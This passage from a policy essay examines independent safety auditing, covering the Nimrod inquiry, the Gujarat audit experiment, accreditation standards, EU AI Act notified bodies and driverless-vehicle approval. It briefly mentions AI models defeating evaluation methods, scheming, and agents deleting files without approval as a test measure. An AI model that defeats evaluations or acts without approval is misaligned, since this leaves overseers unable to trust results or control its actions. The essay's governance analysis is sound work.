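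One objection to the third premise is that outsiders know too little and have too little time. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators of frontier AI rarely get more than a few weeks, and estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full-time. Strict independence makes the shortage worse because it excludes many of the people who know the systems best. But the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found an undefined central term and a counterexample without any inside access, so outsiders can find some serious faults, though nobody knows what share they find.

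The objection to the fourth premise is that a developer can often ignore a voluntary audit, or keep it private and hire another auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unsafe tractor. If the manufacturer can try three auditors and show only the best report, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, and the ratio falls from 5 to about 2. Laws, contracts and insurers can attach consequences to a bad report. However, more serious consequences give the developer more reason to pressure the auditor, so strengthening the fourth premise can weaken the second.

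### The Nimrod's independent adviser

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, examined what QinetiQ, a defence technology company, did as independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team wrote the third.

BAE Systems had left many of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was both. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* says the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of this at handover meetings in 2004. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. It never clarified its role, and it signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then classed the fire hazard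 as "Tolerable". It had also failed to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case properly.

The reports would have shown QinetiQ the open hazards. To find the factual errors, it would have had to look at the aircraft or talk to the people who flew and maintained it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists several:

- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the affected zone, which had none.
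- It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, so on an organisation chart it would have looked independent enough for IEC's strictest grade. But both companies worked for the project team, which had helped write the safety case and wanted it finished. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". The main failure was in the third premise, because QinetiQ didn't read the reports and so had almost no chance of finding a fault in them.

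By December 2009 the ministry had accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority under a senior officer, according to his public statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). He also wanted the ministry to repair its relationships with BAE Systems and QinetiQ. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he called for independence in setting policy, regulating, auditing and enforcing. He added that an organisation that hires outsiders must remain an "intelligent customer", able to judge their work.

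The Nimrod case is a single example, and it became famous because the checks failed. It cannot show how often independent advice works, because nobody counts the accidents that other advisers prevented.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues have much better evidence, because they changed the auditors' incentives and measured the result. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, well below the 40,000 or so that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost, and some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

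The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed the rules for 233, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
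- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had colleges recheck some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

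Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 per cent of readings across all pollutants met the limit, but 56 per cent of the colleges' readings did. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, about one in three of their "compliant" readings was false under the old system and about one in twelve under the new one.

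Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. This result is also evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues cite from earlier research on accountants, that auditors close to their clients find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

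Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Factories cleaned up where an honest report would have harmed them most, as the fourth premise suggests.

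Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the changes at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but its timing was not randomised. The new rules did not end false reporting. For smoke particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

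### How far Gujarat transfers to safety cases

Safety-case auditors face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, but their work is different. Two competent people who sample the same chimney a week apart should get similar numbers. Some parts of a safety case can be checked in a similar way. A second team could repeat the tractor's rain trials, or retrace a fifth of the links between claims and evidence that the first auditor approved. But no instrument can measure whether a hazard list is complete, and two honest experts may disagree about it. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team, they might leave out an unusual doubt because nobody else was likely to raise it. It would be safer to pay auditors for justified doubts, or to plant known faults in a safety case and count how many they find.

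Random assignment also depends on having enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same routine work. A regulator who chose a frontier AI auditor at random might send a specialist in biological risks to assess a model's ability to deceive. The new auditor would also need time to learn the system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a long time.

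Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory that submitted no audit. An AI developer, by contrast, can decline a voluntary audit if it dislikes the assigned auditor. A central pool and random assignment therefore work only if a law, or at least a powerful customer or insurer, requires the audit.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The auditor will lose this client after a fixed term anyway | Each new auditor has to learn the system again |
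| Payment from a pool | The client cannot reward or punish the auditor through the fee | The client may still choose the auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | The client cannot shop for leniency | The regulator must know who is competent |
| Ban on consulting for audit clients | The auditor does not check its own advice or protect a larger contract | Fewer experts are eligible |
| Auditor liability | A careless approval can cost the auditor money | Auditors may narrow their scope and hedge their conclusions |
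| Publication of reports | Outsiders can compare the verdict with the reasons and with later events | Companies remove sensitive evidence |

On the evidence, rotation looks like the weakest safeguard. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still did not report most readings above the limit. Even when an auditor must give up one client, a reputation for leniency helps it find the next.

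Assigning auditors, paying them from a pool and rechecking their work are most effective when combined. Duflo and colleagues explain that higher pay without monitoring invites secret side payments, and that rechecks do little if factories can still choose a lenient auditor. Assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible funders of frontier AI audits, but find too little evidence to recommend one. They think insurers deserve particular attention because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. However, this incentive only covers losses up to the policy limit. An insurer that has promised at most $1 billion loses no more if the damage reaches $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to investigate the worst accidents thoroughly.

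A consulting ban is simpler to enforce, and accreditation bodies already enforce similar impartiality rules for certifiers. In 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States restricted the other services that financial auditors could sell to their audit clients. In frontier AI, a strict ban might exclude most people able to do the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently worked for a developer could act as subcontractors on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

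Liability is most useful against plain negligence. A court could easily establish that an adviser had signed off reports without reading them, as QinetiQ did. It would struggle much more to decide whether an auditor had been too generous in judging 40 rain trials. Even if found liable, a small non-profit could not pay for a major accident. Brundage and colleagues mention a cheaper measure, a personal signature from the lead auditor, which research on financial audits has linked to better results.

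Publication deters auditor shopping only if it starts before the result is known. If the tractor's manufacturer had to register each audit publicly when it signed the contract, a missing report would be noticeable even if the findings stayed confidential. The register could also name who paid, how much of the auditor's income came from that client, and whether the auditor had advised it before. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms and public disclosure of such ties.

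Driverless vehicles seem a better place than frontier AI to try the full Gujarat package, because regulators already license the vehicles in many places and a second team can repeat many of the tests. Frontier AI has too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make sense yet, but developers could adopt a public register, signed reports and rechecks by a second team now.

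## Accreditation: who checks the auditors

An independent auditor is more likely to report the faults it finds, but an auditor that doesn't understand the system will find few of them. People who rely on a certificate can seldom judge the auditor's competence themselves. Accreditation gives them some assurance, because an authoritative body has examined the auditor or certifier and recognised it as competent and impartial for a defined scope.

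### The chain above the auditor

Suppose a depot manager receives a certificate for the yard tractor manufacturer's safety management system. A certifier sent one of its auditors to the factory, reviewed the findings and issued the certificate. An accreditation body had earlier examined the certifier. Certifiers are mostly private companies, but each EU country has a single national accreditation body that operates as a non-profit public authority (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*).

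Accreditation bodies check one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for their work, in peer evaluations supported by regional associations such as European Accreditation. A body that passes can join an international arrangement whose members accept results from each other's accredited certifiers and laboratories.

Until the end of 2025, there were two such arrangements, one mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies and the other mainly for certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced the organisations that ran them and launched a single arrangement. Existing accreditations remain valid during the transition.

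UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A depot in Canada can accept a certificate from a certifier accredited in Germany without asking a Canadian body to examine the certifier again. However, if one accreditation body is too lenient, other countries accept its mistakes too. Peer evaluators know the work but have a reason to be lenient, because staff from the body they evaluate this year may later evaluate their own.

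Each check is also further from the tractor than the one below it. Peer evaluators examine how the accreditation body works, the accreditation body examines how the certifier works, and the certifier's auditors examine how the manufacturer works. If those auditors never watch the tractor operate in the rain, nobody higher up the chain will.

### Which standard governs which activity

An accreditation covers particular activities, and a different standard applies to each.

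| Standard | Who must meet it | What that body could do for the yard tractor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certify the manufacturer's safety management system |
| ISO/IEC 42006, with 17021-1 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Certify how the manufacturer manages its use of AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, services and processes | Certify that the tractor meets stated product requirements |
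| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspect a tractor at the depot |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure the stopping distance or calibrate the rain gauge |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Accredit any of the bodies above, but not certify the tractor |

A depot manager who reads that a certifier is "accredited" therefore needs to ask what the accreditation covers. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names, point out that accreditation under 17021-1 alone does not make a certifier competent to assess technical systems. Inspection bodies are accredited under 17020, which does not cover the assessment of quality management systems.

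Assessing a safety case takes both kinds of competence. None of these standards is specifically about judging a safety argument, but 17065 is probably the closest. European Accreditation prefers it for the EU AI Act's third-party procedure, in which the assessor examines technical documentation as well as the quality management system. It prefers 17021-1 for some procedures under other product laws, including the one on machinery, but adds a requirement that the auditor be able "to make professional judgments related to product requirements".

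Railways offer a precedent for using the inspection standard. Under a 2013 EU regulation, an independent body assesses how a railway company has managed the risks of a significant change, such as a new signalling system, and that body must meet 17020. So accreditation can cover judgements about risk, at least in an industry with long experience of the hazards.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

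ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. According to ISO/IEC (2025), certification is open to organisations that "provide, develop or use AI systems". An insurance office that uses a purchased chatbot can therefore seek the same certificate as a company that trains its own AI models.

Suppose the tractor's manufacturer applies. The auditors find that it has assessed the risks of its detection network, named a person responsible for each, trained its staff and scheduled a yearly review. The manufacturer gets its certificate while its engineers still work to a requirement that specifies "a standing adult". An unusually alert auditor might notice the wording and object to the risk assessment. Even then, the certificate would cover the organisation and a range of its activities, not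 whether software release 4.2 detects people at 15 metres in rain or whether the safety case supports that claim.

ISO/IEC 42006 makes auditors more likely to know something about AI, but does not change what they certify. ISO explains that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a new certification market in which certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, but 42006 did not follow until 2025, so for more than a year companies could buy certificates with no international standard for the people issuing them.

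### How a certifier becomes accredited

When a certifier already accredited for quality management systems applies to add AI management systems, its application defines the scope it wants. The accreditation body must first confirm that it has people who can assess that scope. A reviewer then compares the certifier's procedures with the standards clause by clause, using a form such as the NABCB checklist for 17021-1 and 42006.

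The accreditation body's assessors next visit the certifier's office. They read the files of past audits, look at how the certifier decided that each auditor was competent, and interview staff. An assessor also accompanies the certifier's team on at least one client audit and watches it work, which is called a witnessed audit. People who took no part in the assessment make the accreditation decision.

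Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation cycle lasts at most five years, and the accreditation body normally assesses the certifier on site at least every two years. If the certifier stops meeting the requirements, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the accreditation, or reduce its scope. For example, a certifier whose only auditor with machine-learning experience resigned might lose its accreditation for AI management systems but keep it for quality management.

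Witnessed audits come closest to the certifier's real work, but there are few of them. Suppose a certifier carries out 1,000 audits a year, a careless auditor leads ten of them, and the accreditation body witnesses five chosen at random. The chance that it sees none of the careless auditor's work is:

(990/1000) × (989/999) × (988/998) × (987/997) × (986/996) ≈ 0.95

After three such years the chance is still about 86 per cent. Accreditation bodies can improve on this by choosing risky audits to observe, but auditors who know an assessor is watching will probably be more careful that day.

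A witness also watches the audit without repeating it, unlike the colleges that rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. Proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample, provide a similar check on testing laboratories. A certifier can keep excellent files, send well-trained auditors and pass every witnessed audit without anyone finding out how many serious faults its auditors miss.

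### Designation as a notified body

Accreditation recognises competence but does not by itself give legal authority. Where EU product law requires an outside assessment, only a notified body can carry it out. An organisation that wants to become one applies to the notifying authority in its own country, which checks the applicant's competence and independence. Accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence, though not the only one.

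If the authority is satisfied, it informs the European Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this notice as official communication that a body "has been verified and designated". Under the AI Act, the Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence.

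A designation under the AI Act also has a scope, which the codes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV* describe by product law, type of biometric system and technology. A body might have one code for medical devices and another for machine learning on images and video. Agentic AI shares a code with "other emerging AI technologies", so a body with that code could have experience with some of these technologies but not others.

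The notified body's task has also broadened. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the original Act because it let some products pass after an examination of the AI system, without a check of the quality management system behind it. They warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would let other products pass on the quality system alone. Parliament and the Council avoided both gaps in the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Where a notified body assesses a product containing high-risk AI, it must now examine both the quality system and the technical documentation, and keep the quality system under surveillance.

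However, most systems with safety cases do not go through this procedure. Vehicles have always been outside it, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery out too. A tractor used only inside depots would therefore come under machinery law and its notified bodies. The Act has no notified-body procedure for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission supervises itself. For AI systems that its AI Office supervises, the Commission will also be responsible for any third-party assessment the law requires before sale.

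### Technical services and the people who audit driverless cars

Vehicle makers deal with a technical service instead, which a vehicle approval authority designates to test, inspect or audit on its behalf. The EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, divides this work into four categories:

- Category A covers tests in the technical service's own facilities.
- Category B covers supervision of tests at the manufacturer's or somebody else's facilities.
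- Category C covers audits of the manufacturer's procedures for keeping production in line with the approved vehicle.
- Category D covers tests or inspections of vehicles and parts from production.

Laboratories in category A work to ISO/IEC 17025, auditors in category C to ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the other two categories to the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020. These categories suit brakes and headlamps well, but none is specifically for judging whether a safety argument holds, so the rules on automated driving have to add their own requirements.

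UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the people who audit the manufacturer and assess the safety concept to be competent as auditors or assessors in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They must also be able to relate this work to the rules on cybersecurity, and should show their competence through qualifications or training records. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems has a similar clause.

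This is a better test than a general auditing qualification because it names the two standards an assessor is most likely to need. But it doesn't require knowledge of machine learning, so someone who knew both standards thoroughly could satisfy the clause without understanding how a training set can make a detector look better than it is. A training record is also weaker evidence of understanding than of attendance.

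### Three kinds of knowledge

An assessor of the tractor's safety case has to understand safety engineering, machine learning and freight depots. Few people know all three. Suppose a large certifier has 200 technical staff, of whom 40 know safety engineering, 20 know machine learning and 10 know depots. If these skills were spread independently, the expected number of people with all three would be:

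200 × (40/200) × (20/200) × (10/200) = 0.2

Only one certifier in about five would have such a person, so certifiers have to send teams. A team can include every relevant skill and still miss a fault that lies between its members' specialities. For example, the machine-learning specialist checks that the images labelled "person" show people. The safety engineer checks only that a requirement about people is linked to a test about people. The depot expert knows that drivers crouch to look at their tyres, but never sees the images. At least one member needs to know enough about the others' subjects to ask what "person" means in each document.

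Personnel certificates cover some of this knowledge. Training companies offer certificates in functional safety and courses for lead auditors under ISO/IEC 42001. Candidates typically attend a course and pass an examination, and some schemes also require years of experience. These certificates are reasonable evidence that someone knows a standard and its vocabulary. But a person could hold both kinds without having trained a neural network or visited a depot at night, and an examination with model answers cannot easily test whether a candidate would notice that a hazard is missing from the log.

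Accreditation bodies need the same knowledge as auditors. An assessor who witnesses the tractor audit has to recognise that the auditor should have asked for images of crouching people. Evaluators of frontier AI are already scarce, and each one who joins an accreditation body is no longer available to do evaluations.

### How many notified bodies there are for AI

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act was probably still zero, or close to it, in late 2026. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote before the 2026 regulation became law that designation could start only after the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary implementing acts. It thought this might happen in early 2027. The Commission must publish and update a list of designated bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*.

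EU governments were supposed to name the responsible authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. That October, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had warned that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. The EU later postponed the requirements for high-risk AI, citing the delay in setting up conformity assessment as one reason. The requirements will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

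Team-NB doubts that even this leaves enough time. If designation began in February 2027 and took a year, the new bodies would have about six months before the deadline to assess every AI medical device that needed it. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and says late technical standards will complicate each assessment.

As a stopgap, the 2026 regulation lets notified bodies from other product sectors assess high-risk AI now if an authority has already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that must apply under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application if the product law allows it.

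The wording leaves some doubt about what happens after that date. The regulation's introductory text describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, while the article only sets the deadline for applying. If the power ended in January 2028, bodies still waiting for designation would lose it about six months before the requirements took effect. If it continued, some bodies would assess AI before anyone had fully examined their competence to do so.

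### Whether to accredit reviewers of frontier AI now

Much of the outside review of AI is done by people and organizations that are not accredited for that work. METR was not accredited to review Anthropic's risk reports, and neither were the six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case. UL 4600 allows an employee of the developer to act as the independent assessor. TÜV SÜD holds many accreditations, but an accreditation to certify quality management systems would not show that it can judge a safety argument against AVSC's best practice.

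METR and the DeepMind reviewers nevertheless found serious problems. Outside assurance about a reviewer would be most useful when the evidence is secret, as in METR's November 2026 assessment, because readers cannot check the reviewer's reasoning.

One argument for accrediting auditors early is that a developer's customers have no simple way to tell a lenient auditor from a good one. Many accreditation rules, including those on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and record-keeping, also don't depend on settled methods of testing AI. For example, an auditor should disclose that it owns shares in a developer even if no one knows how to measure scheming. Waiting also has a downside, because setting up authorities and training people takes years, as the EU's experience with notified bodies suggests.

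However, an accreditation body needs criteria, and for frontier AI it would have to base them on methods that may be obsolete within a year. Auditors would then have a reason to follow the approved method even after they knew how a model could defeat it. The paperwork would also burden a small non-profit more than a large certification company, although the non-profit may understand the models better. And a regulator could rely on a judgement because the report is labelled "accredited", even though two equally competent teams might not agree on it.

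In Gujarat, false readings were common while factories chose and paid their auditors, even though all the audit firms were certified for the work. Early accreditation would therefore have to be combined with a change in who pays the auditor, or with surprise rechecks.

The disagreement shrinks if accreditation doesn't have to cover a whole safety assessment at once. An accreditation body could start with auditors' conduct: their independence, security, records and whether they stay within their competence. It could also accredit repeatable tests, such as measuring how often an agent deletes files without approval on a fixed set of tasks. It should wait to accredit auditors' judgements about whether the results make a model safe enough.

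How long to wait before accrediting auditors is partly an empirical question. Several teams could separately assess the same safety case, with the same access and with faults planted in it, then compare the faults they found and the conclusions they reached. If they mostly agreed and found most of the planted faults, an accreditation body would have a definite standard for testing new applicants. If each team found different faults, a reader could infer very little from one team's accreditation about what the others would have found.

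## What a certificate permits in law

A certificate from an accredited certifier may have no legal effect, however careful the certifier's work. Waymo's cars were carrying passengers before TÜV SÜD audited the company, and a failed audit would not by itself have stopped them. Elsewhere, a manufacturer may not sell a machine until an outside body has certified it, or a vehicle until a public authority has approved it. TÜV SÜD works under all of these arrangements, so readers cannot tell from its name on a document whether anyone may sell the product.

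A voluntary certificate matters only to people who choose to rely on it. If a port's contract requires the manufacturer of its yard tractors to keep a certified safety management system, the port can return the tractors if the certifier withdraws the certificate. A depot with no such clause can keep using its tractors from the same manufacturer.

Where the law requires a third-party assessment, the assessor's decision has legal force even if the assessor is a private company. No official has to examine the tractor before it goes on sale. If the law requires an approval instead, a public authority decides. A technical service may do nearly all the examining, but its favourable report is only evidence for the authority, which can ask for more tests or refuse approval.

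### Vehicles in the European Union

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving, as amended in March 2026, requires approval for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, travel a predefined route between fixed points, or park themselves. To sell a faster version of the campus shuttle for public roads, a manufacturer would apply to the approval authority of one EU country. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, would audit the manufacturer, assess the design and test the vehicle.

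| Work | What the examiners look at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether the safety management system is effective and people follow it | A certificate of compliance, valid for at most three years |
| Assessment | The safety concept (the measures that keep the vehicle safe), with the hazard analysis and validation results behind it | An assessment report, with a summary attached to the approval certificate |
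| Tests | The vehicle on a track and on the road, with and without faults | Test reports that support or contradict the manufacturer's documents |

The manufacturer gives the authority a short description of the system and a formal documentation package. It may keep its most sensitive analyses, including the detailed hazard analysis, rather than submit them, but it must let the authority inspect them, for example at its engineering offices. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no comparable right of inspection.

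The examiners inspect the analysis in both directions, checking that the design deals with each possible hazard and then looking for hazards that the design could create. They also check that the validation plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios and that the manufacturer completed them. However, the Commission requires "targeted spot checks", so the examiners could easily miss one unsupported claim among hundreds, as they could with any sample.

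The manufacturer must show that its system poses no more risk than manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose human drivers on comparable routes injure 100 people per billion kilometres, five of them beside stopped school buses. A driverless fleet that injured 30 people over the same distance, ten of them beside stopped school buses, would be much safer overall but would fail the requirement in the school-bus scenario. Under this rule, Waymo could not have answered concerns about school buses by citing its average crash rate.

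Driving data can rarely prove a claim about a single scenario. At 95 per cent confidence, 30 million kilometres without an injury would support an overall rate below 100 injuries per billion kilometres. Supporting a rate below five per billion for injuries beside school buses would take 600 million kilometres without such an injury. Manufacturers will therefore need simulation and staged tests for most scenarios.

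The authority chooses the test conditions, such as the vehicle's speed and the type of target, and it may not rely on simulation alone. Where the operational design domain includes them, the tests use a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist target moving at 15 km/h, and harmless objects such as a manhole lid. The vehicle must not brake hard for the harmless objects. Testers also feed false signals to individual units to imitate a fault.

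The listed scenarios are a minimum. They include stationary, crossing and swerving pedestrians but not crouching ones, so an examiner would have to think of that case and ask for it. The test vehicle can carry any permissible load, and the manufacturer uses documents to show that the system works at every other load. If the testers ran the shuttle empty, they could also miss the mistake about its stopping distance with twelve people on board, unless the assessor checked those documents closely.

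A manufacturer cannot get the approval without a valid certificate for its safety management system. The authority may check the system at any time, and it must withdraw the certificate if it finds major nonconformities that the manufacturer does not address immediately. That is stricter than the rule for voluntary certificates, which a certifier can leave suspended for six months while the client works on the problem. The manufacturer must pass another audit to renew its certificate after three years.

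The 2026 amendment extended the manufacturer's responsibility beyond suppliers to any organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the driving system, including service providers. The European Commission now requires the manufacturer to have arrangements with these organisations so that their safety management meets most of the requirements that apply to the manufacturer's own. A company that supplied remote assistants for the shuttle would probably fall under this rule.

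An approval lets the manufacturer put the vehicle on the market, but it does not guarantee that the vehicle may drive on public roads. EU countries still regulate traffic and local transport services, and they do not have to designate any area or route for driverless vehicles. In Germany, for example, a regional authority must also approve the operating area.

Most driverless vehicles reach the EU market under a small-series scheme, which also limits registrations to 1,500 of each type a year. For comparison, Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars, more than a manufacturer could register of one type in two years under the scheme. The Commission began lifting the limit in March 2026. It started with vehicles that park themselves because carmakers were ready to produce them in large numbers.

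Once the audit and assessment satisfy the authority, the law treats the remaining risk as acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service. The manufacturer is still responsible for the safety of the driving system throughout its life.

### Mobileye's recommendation from TÜV SÜD

In March 2026 TÜV SÜD issued a "formal recommendation" for the safety management system of Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving technology to carmakers. The recommendation concerned Level 4 systems, which drive without human backup under defined conditions. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* describes the audit as confirming Mobileye's "conformity with Regulation (EU) 2022/1426". The recommendation covered only the management system, although that phrase could be read as referring to the whole regulation.

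Under the regulation, an approval authority grants the certificate for that system, after an audit that a technical service may carry out. Before a manufacturer could sell a vehicle that used Mobileye's technology, several steps would remain:

1. The authority would have to accept the audit and issue the certificate.
2. Examiners would have to assess the safety concept of a particular vehicle type and test it.
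3. The authority would have to approve the driving system, and the vehicle as a whole would need approval too.

A carmaker applying for the approval would need its own certificate. It could use Mobileye's audit to show that its supplier managed safety properly, which might spare both companies a second audit of the same processes.

The recommendation was closer to legal permission than TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo was, because in Mobileye's case the auditors used criteria from the law and an authority could act on their result. But it didn't permit anybody to sell a car, and it provided no direct evidence about how well a Mobileye vehicle drives.

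### UN Regulation 185

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is also meant for countries with other systems, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

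UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the main requirements. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. It must show that its simulations and other test environments are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It must also monitor and report how its vehicles perform in use and fit each one with a device that stores safety data.

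The safety case is more prominent in the proposal for GTR 26 than in the EU regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, describes a comprehensive safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

An authority's own tests are confirmatory, meaning they check whether the vehicle behaves as the manufacturer's documents predict. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its shuttle stops for pedestrians in rain, and the authority tests this on a wet track. If the shuttle stops, the result supports the claim in the conditions tested. If it doesn't, the authority would have reason to doubt that claim and every other claim based on the same simulation or data, and so to re-examine much of the safety case.

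The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard could be harder to meet than one based on human drivers in general, whose crashes include those caused by drunkenness and texting. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance, and competent drivers would have caused only 60. A vehicle that caused 80 over the same distance would be safer than human drivers in general but would not meet the standard. The difference from EU law may be small in practice, because the Commission also tells manufacturers to consider data on careful and competent drivers when they set their acceptance criteria.

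Reporting after approval lets the authority find out whether the safety case was right, but how much it learns will depend on what manufacturers must report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance on the UN rules includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". If a threshold required a collision, a manufacturer would not have to report a car that drove past a school bus without hitting anybody.

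#### When the UN rules take effect

In December 2026, no authority could yet grant an approval under Regulation 185, because the June vote had not brought it into force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. If adopted, it should take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or said that they do not intend to apply it yet. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the depositary notice is the better guide because it sets out the legal procedure.

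Countries that apply the regulation will recognise one another's approvals. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also bind authorities that receive approvals from abroad. Britain's delegate replied that they would bind only the authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is reasonable, since recognition would save little work if every country repeated the assessment. But a lenient authority's mistakes can then spread to other countries, as they can with accreditation.

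The authorities will probably start without agreed guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that negotiators sent a draft to the UN forum for discussion in November 2026 and expect a vote in March 2027. Some countries wanted to finish sooner, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The draft covers how to structure a safety case and what evidence can satisfy each requirement. Until countries agree on these points, two authorities could reasonably reach different decisions on the same case.

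A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching instruction for assessors, and some instructions have no matching requirement. An assessor who follows one of these instructions may find a weakness but have no requirement to cite against it. The paper offers three options for discussion, which are to align the two parts, simplify the instructions or remove them.

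Another British paper, written with the country's vehicle approval agency, considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier such as Mobileye could then have its system assessed once for several carmakers. But a driving system's safety depends on the vehicle's brakes and on where its sensors sit, so the requirements are hard to divide between system and vehicle. The paper also warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

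Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators may struggle to find out why such a model caused an accident. Japan proposes identifying the issues before considering whether the UN rules need specific amendments.

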